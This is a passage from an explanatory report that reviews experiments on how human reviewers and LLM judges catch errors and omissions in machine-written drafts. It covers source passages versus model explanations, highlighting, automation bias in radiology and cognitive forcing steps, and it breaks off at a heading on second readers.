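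Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planting with double reading. Volunteers searched images for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs that resembled tumours in another. In double reading, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In planting, one person read each image, and the researchers added enough images with targets that 44% of all images contained one. With the discs, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, so people were more willing to report a target but apparently no better at recognising one. With the letters, planting also increased the average time people took to decide that a target was absent, from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Only seven pairs did the double reading in each experiment, too few to rule out a modest benefit from planting, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

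Improving reviewers' attention would also take many more planted errors than measuring detection. To raise the share of wrong elements in the 200 documents from 1% to 10%, a team would have to plant 720 errors, nearly four per document, and then remove them all.

### How long the reading takes

Chung and colleagues' clinicians took about 146 seconds per judgement. At that pace, checking a 40-element document takes about 97 minutes, and checking all 200 documents takes 325 hours.

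In those 325 hours, the first reader catches 48 errors, or one every 6.8 hours. A second reader needs another 325 hours and catches one new error every 17 hours if all errors are equally visible, or one every 34 hours if 20 are invisible to both readers. Planting 100 errors adds only about four hours to check the elements they replaced, plus the time it takes to write and remove the planted errors.

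Software could display the source passage next to each element so that reviewers wouldn't have to search a long record. If each comparison then took an assumed 30 seconds, one document would take 20 minutes and the whole batch 67 hours. Searching the source for omissions takes extra time, which depends on the length of the source and not on the number of elements.

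## Experiments on showing reviewers the source

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had people check answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from articles (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). With three passages from the article next to each answer, people took 33 seconds on average, which is close to the assumption that a reviewer needs about 30 seconds to compare an element with a passage displayed next to it. The researchers also tested the full article and a model's explanation, and they published enough figures to estimate how many errors each group caught.

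### The article, three passages or an explanation

The 162 participants were members of the American public recruited online. Each checked 15 answers about three science news articles on threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A model had been told to invent plausible wrong answers, and a researcher had edited them to match the right ones in format and detail. For example, one article reported that leaving carrion for predators cut their raids on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

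The researchers split the participants into three groups of 54. Only the first group could open and search the whole article. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and its heading, according to a standard search formula. The third saw a language model's explanation. The researchers had told this model to justify the answer, but they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in.

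| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the aid, of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The times cover only answers that people judged correctly. About 70% of the answers were right, so a perfect reviewer would have accepted about 70%, but the people with explanations accepted far more. A manager who looked only at time and accuracy would miss this and choose the explanations, since the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

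### How many errors each group caught

Accuracy and acceptance together determine the detection rate, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Take 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and suppose the group with the full article rejected *x* of the wrong ones. This group judged 85.7 answers correctly, so it must have accepted 85.7 − *x* right ones. It also accepted the 30 − *x* wrong answers that it missed. The two add up to the 71.5 answers it accepted:

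> (85.7 − *x*) + (30 − *x*) = 71.5, so *x* = 22.1

The group therefore caught 22.1 of the 30 wrong answers, or 74%. It accepted 63.6 of the 70 right answers and rejected the other 6.4, a false-alarm rate of 9%. The same steps for the other groups give these results:

| Calculated, assuming exactly 30% wrong | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
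| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates depend little on the assumed share of wrong answers. If the true share was 27% or 33%, each detection rate changes by less than four percentage points and the order stays the same. In the paper's own comparison of accuracy on the wrong answers alone, the explanation group also did worse than the article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and the passage group, by 1.78. (In the second comparison the paper names the explanation group twice, evidently a misprint.) The difference between 74% and 81% is less certain, and it came with more false alarms.

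The calculated rates give a signal detection sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations. The criterion, the amount of evidence people wanted before rejecting an answer, is about 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively. People with explanations may therefore have been nearly as able to tell the answers apart, but much less willing to call one wrong. The averages are also consistent with people simply following the explanation, rejecting an answer when the model criticised it and accepting the rest.

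Participants did not seem to notice the problem. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, and participants given explanations rated their aid more useful than participants given the article rated theirs. A company that chose an aid by asking reviewers which they preferred could end up with the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

The passages look like the best choice, but false alarms could use up the time they save. In the earlier example of 8,000 elements with 80 errors, checking with passages would take about 73 hours at these speeds, instead of 102 with the full source. At these rates, reviewers with passages would catch 65 errors instead of 59, but would also reject about 1,260 correct elements instead of 720. Settling the 540 extra false alarms would take about 22 hours, most of the 28 saved, if each took as long as one judgement by Chung and colleagues'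 clinicians. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer elements when errors are that rare, which would lower both the number of false alarms and the detection rate.

### Answers that combine several passages

The type of aid made little difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. On answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. This comparison by Irons and colleagues was exploratory, so it needs confirming.

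For example, the capercaillie article recommended feeding predators across estates in the Cairngorms, a Scottish mountain range. One wrong answer recommended seasonal feeding stations there, restrictions on hunting permits for predators, and a public education campaign. The first item is nearly right, but to reject the other two, a reader has to know that the article never recommends them. Readers with the whole article can check this, while those with only three paragraphs can't tell whether the hunting permits appear elsewhere. They may reject the answer to be safe, which would explain why they accepted fewer of the complex answers than the article group did. Readers with an explanation see only the points that the model included.

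An explanation also lets people skip a tedious comparison. The researchers suggest that people accepted the AI's answer when checking it was hard. They relate this to older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information tend to help people, while machines that recommend a decision make people worse at noticing the machine's errors.

Reviewers who see only retrieved passages may miss omissions. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people extracted information faster from retrieved passages than from full documents, but missed more of it. The search in their own study started from the answer, so it would tend to find text about whatever the answer mentioned. For patient 1047, a search based on the draft narrative would be unlikely to return the medication listing that shows the ibuprofen.

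### Explanations when the reader can check the answer anyway

An explanation should help a reader who could not otherwise judge the answer, provided it contains information that exposes the error. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with competition mathematics. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test each judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. That difference is too small to mean much with 19 people, but it does not support the idea that more explanation leads to better checking. These students could work out the problems themselves, so the reasoning added little.

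The rest of the study used language models instead of human raters. The models agreed only moderately with the students, so the results are only suggestive. Rewording an explanation in a different style or adding calibrated expressions of confidence did not help these raters separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding outside information did help, which for factual questions meant rewriting explanations using the results of an external fact-check. More accurate models also tended to produce explanations that were less useful for spotting their remaining errors. If people respond in the same way, explanations could become less useful for checking answers as models improve.

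Another option is to have a model argue both for and against the answer. According to Irons and colleagues, experiments on checking claims suggest that this reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. Their own experiment tested only one-sided explanations, and only in place of the source, so it can't show what happens when a reviewer has both the source and an explanation.

### Highlighted facts

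A model can also point to facts in the source without arguing for its answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models colour the key facts in a question and the matching places in their worked answer. The questions were arithmetic problems and reading questions about short passages. From a set of 120 answers, half of them wrong, 63 students judged ten each. Some students saw only highlighted answers and others saw only plain ones, with at most two minutes per answer.

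| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made the students faster and better at recognising right answers but worse at catching wrong ones. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

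Because models are usually right, the researchers estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy across a whole dataset. By their figures, this holds whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But in 1,000 answers with ten errors, readers with highlights would raise about 56 fewer false alarms and miss about two more of the errors. The reduction in false alarms could justify the extra missed errors when sorting customer enquiries, but might not when checking doses.

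This result complicates the advice to show reviewers the source. Both groups of students saw the full question and the model's reasoning, and the only difference was that for one group the model had marked which facts to look at. A model that misses a condition in the question will probably not highlight it, so a reader who follows the highlights may miss it too. Highlights that mark suspected errors instead of supporting facts would have a different effect. The loss could also be smaller for a reviewer who only has to match a date, because some of the wrong answers contained faulty arithmetic or logic, which comparing the facts with the question would not reveal.

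### Links from claims to evidence

One team that tested source aids used professionals as participants. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked NASA scientists and engineers to edit two machine-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked.

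For one draft, the chatbot's answers came with ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage. For the other, participants used PaperTrail, which splits each answer into claims, links each claim to evidence in the papers, marks claims without support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Its output is close to a machine-made element list. The researchers varied which interface came first. They analysed results from 26 people, after excluding 12 who rushed, entered gibberish or couldn't use the system properly because it was slow.

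People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail than after using ordinary citations, with average scores of 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7. But they did not edit more. On a scale where 1 means the draft is unchanged, the edited texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Their comments help explain why. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that the deadline made them rely on the AI more and check less. Another did not read the papers and did not believe everything the tool said, but thought it "close enough". These people already had enough reasons to doubt the tool, but they needed more time to check what it said.

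Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words people changed, so their result does not show whether the links helped anyone catch errors. A participant who corrected the only wrong number in a draft would score almost the same as one who changed nothing, and a participant who rewrote accurate sentences for style would look more careful than either. The links also appeared with the chatbot's answers and not in the draft, so people had to ask about a sentence before they could check it.

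The list of claims was also incomplete. In tests on two existing collections of scientific claims, the software recovered 88% of the claims people had marked in one and 62% of the claims another model had generated in the other. If the software fails to extract a claim, that claim cannot appear in its list of omissions.

### Choosing the passage to show

Any aid that shows an extract depends on a person or program picking the right one. The usual methods are to search for text similar to the question or to ask the model which sentences it relied on. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested such extracts by asking a model the same question again with only the extract to read. When a search selected 5% of the document, the model reproduced its original answer in 24% to 46% of cases, depending on the collection. When models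 named the sentences themselves, the figure was between 37% and 79%. These were older models, and newer ones may do better. If the model cannot repeat its answer from an extract, a reviewer who sees only that extract may not be able to judge the answer.

The researchers' remedy is to remove sentences from the document until removing any more would change the answer. The remaining text always reproduces the answer, and on average it made up between 3% and 11% of the document. Eight people rated these extracts for twelve questions about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. The extracts averaged 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for extracts found by search. Raters said the new extracts contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search extracts. Without any extract, people searched for keywords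 and typically skimmed about 18 matches.

Nobody counted how many errors these eight people caught, and the CSIRO participants' high ratings for explanations are a reason not to treat usefulness scores as a substitute. Text can also contain an answer without supporting it. In one example, the question asks when a scientific paper appeared, and the extract is an entry in that paper's reference list that contains the right year but refers to a different paper. For patient 1047, the method might display the protocol's sentence about the 20 mg group. A hurried reviewer would see a matching figure, but a careful one would find the sentence valuable because it shows where the mistake came from.

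### Whether anyone opens the source

Reviewers often do not open the source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports how people used the references in several chatbots' answers. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high, even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

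Giving reviewers a source can make a review worse if they don't open it. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier research found that people were more confident in an answer when it came with sources. Those who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the answer, though they still relied on it too often. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that the mere presence of a citation can give readers a false sense that someone has validated the claim. Many citations also lead to a whole web page or paper, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) observes that a link also doesn't show which statements are doubtful.

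The CSIRO experiment does not measure how often people would skip the source, because the researchers removed those cases. They excluded an article if a participant in the first group never opened it, or if a participant in another group opened the supporting text for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who did this on two or more articles. The 74% is therefore the detection rate of people who at least opened the article. If half of a firm's reviewers behaved like them and the other half approved everything unread, the firm would catch about 37% of its errors, fewer than the explanation group did.

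The experiment also had no group without any source, so it does not measure how much a source helps compared with nothing. For these articles the benefit must have been large, since few people know where a particular study of capercaillie took place. The experiment gives stronger evidence about what could replace the full source. The passage group could not open the article either, yet it caught about twice as many errors as the explanation group, so losing access to the full article can't explain the explanation group's poor result. The difference seems to depend on whether people read the original words or someone's argument for the answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues with a similar result, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

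The evidence supports having reviewers open the source rather than read an argument in its place, but this may not be enough. The students caught fewer errors when the model highlighted where to look, even though they had the original text. It is safer for reviewers to find the passage themselves and use the model's suggested passage only as a second check, though none of these experiments tested that order.

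### From lay participants to professionals

No lawyers, clinicians or medical writers took part in these experiments. Irons and colleagues think that professional data curators might accept fewer explanations than their participants did, because curators care about the quality of the data and know how the source documents are organised. Professionals can also recognise some errors without a source. For example, a lawyer who knows that appeals involving a federal agency have a 60-day deadline will not accept 30 days, however persuasive the explanation.

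This advantage is smaller for facts that exist only in one set of documents. If 10 mg and 20 mg are both normal doses, a physician needs the source as much as a member of the public does to tell which one patient 1047 took. Expertise can even make some errors easier to accept, such as the unsupported claim that dehydration caused the patient's kidney injury.

Professionals also face pressures that the experiments left out. The CSIRO participants had three short articles and finished in about 17 minutes, while a reviewer of safety narratives may have hundreds of pages and a filing date. The NASA staff were experienced and nearly all had advanced degrees, but many still left much of the draft alone when time was short. The physicians who checked messages to patients in the study that Fox and colleagues describe caught a far smaller share of errors than the lay people with the full article.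 The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the physicians' result is a reason not to assume that experts catch more errors to begin with.

Reviewers of real drafts would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in these experiments did. The CSIRO participants saw wrong answers about 30% of the time, and the students in the highlighting experiment saw them about half the time. Errors in a model's draft are usually much rarer, and rare errors are easier to miss. Some of the invented answers were also easy to reject, such as one that put a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

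The difference between explanations and original text is more likely to hold, at least for complex statements about facts the reviewer cannot know in advance. A company could test this with its own staff by planting errors in copies of past documents and giving some reviewers the source, some an explanation and some both. The group with both would be the most informative, because commercial tools often show an explanation beside a link to the source, and a reviewer in a hurry can read the explanation without opening the link.

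## Experiments on separate decisions, order of judgement and highlighting

A reviewer checking a draft against its source can approve it as a whole or decide on each element separately, look at the machine's answer before or after forming their own, and read every line or concentrate on those that software has marked. Researchers have tested all of these choices in experiments, but few participants were checking a machine-written document against its source. No published trial appears to have compared element-level sign-off with a single approval of the same machine-written text and counted the errors each group missed, so the evidence for separate decisions comes from related tasks.

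### Judging a summary clause by clause

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles in two ways. People had written some of the summaries, and language models had written the rest. In the first method, three people gave each summary a single score for how faithful it was to the source. In the second, three people marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks into a score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between people's scores for a summary averaged 14.0 when they judged the whole summary and 7.8 when they judged each clause. The difference was larger for the stories, where the averages were 18.5 and 6.8.

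Reviewers can agree more closely without catching more errors. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, two of them false, and each of two reviewers catches a different one. Both give it 95%, so their scores agree perfectly, although each reviewer has missed half of the errors. People who rate a whole text also use the scale differently, so one may give 70 and another 90 after noticing the same faults. Averaging yes-or-no marks removes that difference but doesn't help reviewers notice more faults. Both methods ranked the systems that wrote the summaries in the same order.

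Krishna and colleagues also found that judging a random half of the clauses gave much the same ranking of summaries as judging all the clauses (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). A company assessing the quality of a model's drafts could therefore do half the work. This is less suitable for a document about to go to a regulator, because errors in the unchecked half would remain. They also found that pointing people to the matching sentences in the source helped only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of the source's wording, which is when reviewers need the least help.

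Language models don't always judge an answer better by splitting it into parts, either. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared two ways for a model to decide how well a reference text supports an answer, which were splitting the answer into claims and applying one set of criteria to the whole. On one collection of questions, judging the whole was more accurate for all four models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and most of the difference came from answers that the reference only partly supported. On another collection, splitting was at least as accurate for every model. Combining verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole can introduce errors. Element-level sign-off largely avoids this step, because one contradicted element is enough to block release.

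### Checklists and assigned roles in software inspection

Since the 1990s, software engineers have run controlled experiments on how people find faults in documents. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili reported one of the best known in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, inspected requirements specifications, which describe what a program should do. Some teams read without instructions, and others shared a checklist of general questions. In the remaining teams, each student followed a different procedure, or *scenario*: one looked for inconsistent data, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

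Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than teams with the checklist or teams without instructions. Students with scenarios were better at finding the kind of fault their own scenario covered and no worse at finding other kinds. Students with the checklist did no better than students without instructions. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported the same pattern in 1998.

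Pierfrancesco Fusaro, Filippo Lanubile and Giuseppe Visaggio independently repeated the comparison in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (1997) but found no evidence that scenarios helped.

Results for a related method, *perspective-based reading*, are also mixed. Each reviewer reads as a particular user of the document would, such as a tester who has to write test cases from it. Basili and colleagues tried this with developers at NASA in 1996. Any clear difference favoured the assigned perspectives over the developers' usual way of reading, but the benefit was greater on general documents than on NASA's own. Perhaps the developers already had good habits for reading familiar material, as an experienced reviewer of safety narratives would. In 2001, Oliver Laitenberger and colleagues reported a comparison in which 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom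 inspected code. Teams with perspectives found more defects than teams with checklists, and spent less effort on each defect.

The method relies on people with different tasks noticing different things. Björn Regnell, Per Runeson and Thomas Thelin tested this in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000) with 30 students who read as users, testers or designers, and found no significant difference between the defects that the three groups detected. With ten students to a group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a team should not assume that giving two reviewers different roles will stop them overlooking the same errors.

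These checklists asked general questions about the whole document, so a reader could answer "yes" to "Are all the terms defined?" after a quick look. An element-level record does not allow this. The students' results are therefore weak evidence against element-level sign-off, but they are a good reason not to expect much from a one-page form that asks whether the citations are accurate and the facts correct.

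The scenarios are closer to the work people do in a structured review, because they assign someone to look for what is missing. Having one reader check the draft while another works only from the source goes further, because the two readers then use different material as well as different points of view.

### Asking what is missing

Fox and colleagues studied how language models search for omissions when they act as reviewers. The researchers work at Composo, a company that runs automated checks of this kind. They started with transcripts of medical consultations and notes that they had checked against a list of facts from each transcript. They made faulty versions of each note by removing, adding or altering one fact. A second model, the *judge*, then read the transcript and a note and looked for problems. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact,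 and 112 complete notes.

The researchers built eight simple judges. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score. The researchers put the question to each judge either once or eight times. One measure was how often a judge rated the faulty note below its intact version, with 0.5 equal to chance. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

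In practice, nobody has an intact version to compare with. When the judges saw one note at a time, none of the eight could reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones without too many false alarms. Telling them to look for missing information mostly made them more likely to flag any note. In signal detection terms, it shifted the criterion but hardly changed the sensitivity. One judge that answered yes or no flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

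Detection of omissions improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. A typical list had just under 40 facts. Another model had graded each fact's importance, and the system flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. An alternative method put the whole procedure into one long instruction, written by an optimisation program, and let the model reason. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. It cost about $0.05 a note instead of $0.45, but it returned only a score, whereas the first method identified the missing fact.

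At these rates, both methods would miss most notes with omissions. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the first method would flag about 37 of them, along with 23 complete notes. The second would flag about 55, along with 53 complete notes.

In further tests, the researchers gave a simple judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, and its rating on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When a model gave a separate verdict on each fact, the rating was 0.79. The researchers estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the 0.63 figure comes from a single run. The result is still the most direct evidence for separate decisions in checking machine-written text, although no person made any of the decisions.

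How a team combines the verdicts also matters. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so a pass mark based on coverage could barely separate them. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, such a mark caught 7.6% of the omissions in one subset of the notes. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts. This supports letting one serious omission block release, however well the rest of the document scores. But the rule has to be limited to serious omissions. When the researchers extended it to facts of medium importance, detection on the full set rose to 59.0%, and false alarms reached 35.7% because so many concise notes left such facts out.

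The per-fact method had two weaknesses. It caught none of the 57 omissions where the note mentioned the fact somewhere else, usually under another heading. For example, an allergy could be missing from the list of allergies but appear in a sentence about treatment, where a doctor in a hurry might not see it. A reviewer's list could avoid this by naming the section where each fact belongs. The method was also poor at detecting invented facts, because an invention doesn't reduce the number of real facts that a note covers. Reviewers therefore still need to check the draft's own claims.

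The rates changed considerably on 261 notes written by commercial products. The per-fact method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those where earlier checks had found none. The single long instruction flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the extra flags may have been real omissions that the earlier checks had missed. Still, a hospital that relied on the published error rates would have been surprised by the number of flags. Models can also disagree with clinicians about whether a summary covers a fact. In Lin and colleagues' study of hospital summaries, a model's labels agreed with those of the two clinicians at a kappa of 0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians.

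### Whether people have the same difficulty

People may not share the models' weakness at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite a study in which physicians without the source caught a quarter to a third of planted errors and did about as well on omissions as on factual errors. In another study they cite, clinicians with the source caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught between 42% and 92% of them, with an average of 61.8%, but a reader can often notice a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show how much the source helped.

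There is still a reason to expect a list to help people. It replaces the open-ended question "Is anything missing?", which a tired reviewer can answer "no" at any time, with specific questions that someone can check, such as "Does the narrative mention the ibuprofen?" However, a list made by the reviewer has gaps, and writing it takes time that the reviewer could have spent rereading the draft. A trial could give two groups the same total time to review the same drafts with planted omissions. One group would list the facts in the source first, and the other would read the draft and source however they liked.

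### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Reviewers can follow a machine's suggestions even when they have the original in front of them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how likely each was to show cancer. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

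| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would have seen no reason to worry about the least experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced gave the correct rating less than half the time. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them complacent.

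Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided, and the table may overstate the harm. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that evidence of this kind comes from single studies or limited designs and so cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is. Reading a mammogram also takes more judgement than checking a dose in a table. It is most like a reviewer's decision about whether a legal case supports an argument or whether kidney function has "recovered".

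Training people in how AI works and fails may not be enough to keep it from misleading them. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If a suggestion sways people, they could make their own judgement before seeing it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record provisional findings first.

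Those who went first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Going first made them more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer may have anchored them to their own view instead of the AI's. Recording provisional findings did not slow them down overall, but it might slow a reviewer who has to read a long patient record before opening the draft.

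Judging first is one example of *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). About 200 people chose ingredient substitutions to lower the carbohydrates in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these steps than when they just received a suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed too many. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a team's least motivated reviewers might gain the least.

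Other experiments found smaller benefits or none. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Text Generation* (2024), Zahra Ashktorab and colleagues had people write answers based on documents, with help from a model that sometimes added false information. Forcing steps, such as reading first or formulating an answer before seeing the model's, did not always stop the false information from lowering the quality of the answers. Writing answers from documents is closer to document review than choosing ingredients is, so this finding deserves more weight here.

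In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, then answer again after seeing a model's advice. Some people saw the advice with a warning, some saw it with uncertain passages highlighted, and some had to work out the answer from it. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice but also less likely to follow good advice, so people generally did not get better at choosing when to follow it.

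Rejecting good advice in a quiz leads to a wrong answer, but rejecting a correct element in document review usually leads to another look at the source, which should settle the matter. A procedure that makes people uniformly more suspicious can therefore still be worth having, provided the second look happens and the number of false alarms stays manageable. Wrongly rejecting an element does more harm on questions of judgement, because the source may not settle them. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently failed to use much of the model's help, and making them commit to a diagnosis first might have made that worse.

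A warning takes less effort than any of these steps but seems to do less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle errors from AI advisers. In one, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took its advice on diagnoses. But descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch errors and decide when to rely on the system in three kinds of task. This suggests telling a reviewer that the model often confuses left and right, or takes doses from the wrong group of patients, instead of putting a general notice above every draft.

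Blanchard and colleagues also found that nearly all such experiments measured whether people relied on an answer, and few recorded whether they had checked it. Someone can reject a false statement on a hunch, without opening the source. That counts as a success in the experiment but gives little assurance that the person will catch errors in the next document. A trial of document review should record both what people decided and whether they found the right passage in the source.

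### Marking suspected errors

Software can also highlight the parts of a draft that are likely to be wrong. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the consulting firm Accenture tested this in an early field experiment with 140 of Accenture's research professionals. According to Fortune (2024), the participants wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT output with varying amounts of coloured highlighting. Some colours marked text that was probably correct, and others marked possible errors or omissions.

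The experimenters' own account, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, reports that highlighting could increase accuracy without significantly increasing the time people took, although the fullest version slowed them down. According to MIT Sloan, two kinds of highlighting gave the best balance between accuracy and speed. The experiment used the ChatGPT of its time, whose errors may have been easier to notice than those of current models. Fortune describes the highlighting as part of a hypothetical tool, so the result shows how people respond to highlighting but not how well working software would choose what to highlight.

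Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). People compared cars using a language model that sometimes gave wrong information. Colour-coding its answers by confidence helped them notice the false information and make better choices, because the model was less confident about the figures it got wrong. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, and the colour-coding would then mark the error as safe.

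In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers work with code that a model had suggested. Highlighting the parts that the model had considered least probable gave no benefit over plain code. The programmers worked faster and made better-targeted changes when the highlights marked parts that other programmers would probably have edited. For document review, this favours training the highlighting software on a company's own past corrections over using the model's uncertainty about its words.

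Errors that software fails to mark may be the greatest danger, and neither of these experiments was mainly about them. In a University of Pittsburgh study that Dennis Galletta reported in 2003, students proofread a business letter in an ordinary word processor, with or without a spelling and grammar checker. Students with high verbal test scores left about five errors without the checker and 16 with it. Students with lower scores left about 12 without it and 17 with it. Some had changed correct phrases because the software underlined them, and others had overlooked errors that it did not underline. The checker hurt the stronger students' proofreading more, perhaps because they would have caught many of the unmarked errors without it.

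In newer experiments on medical images, reviewed by Sánchez, readers became much less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer. A reader who sees no mark may assume that the image is clear. Document reviewers could make the same mistake with a paragraph that has no highlighting, especially if the highlighting has been reliable for months.

The effect of highlighting therefore depends on how many errors the software marks and how much less carefully people read the rest. In the invented batch of 80 errors, one reader catches 48 unaided. Suppose the software marks 20 of the 80, about the same share as the share of notes with omissions that Fox and colleagues' per-fact method caught, and the reader catches 19 of those. If the reader still catches 60% of the other 60, the total is 55. If they read the unmarked text less carefully and catch only 40%, the total falls to 43, fewer than without the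 software. If the software marked 60 of the 80, a reader who caught only 40% of the unmarked errors would still do better than without it, catching 57 of the marked errors and eight of the rest, or 65 in all.

A company can find out which case applies by planting errors that its software is known to miss and comparing how well reviewers find them with and without highlighting. Until it knows, reviewers can finish their own check on an unmarked copy, so that they don't rely on the marks, and switch the highlighting on afterwards. This loses most of the time that highlighting could save.

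## Trials of second readers, rotation and breaks in other inspection work

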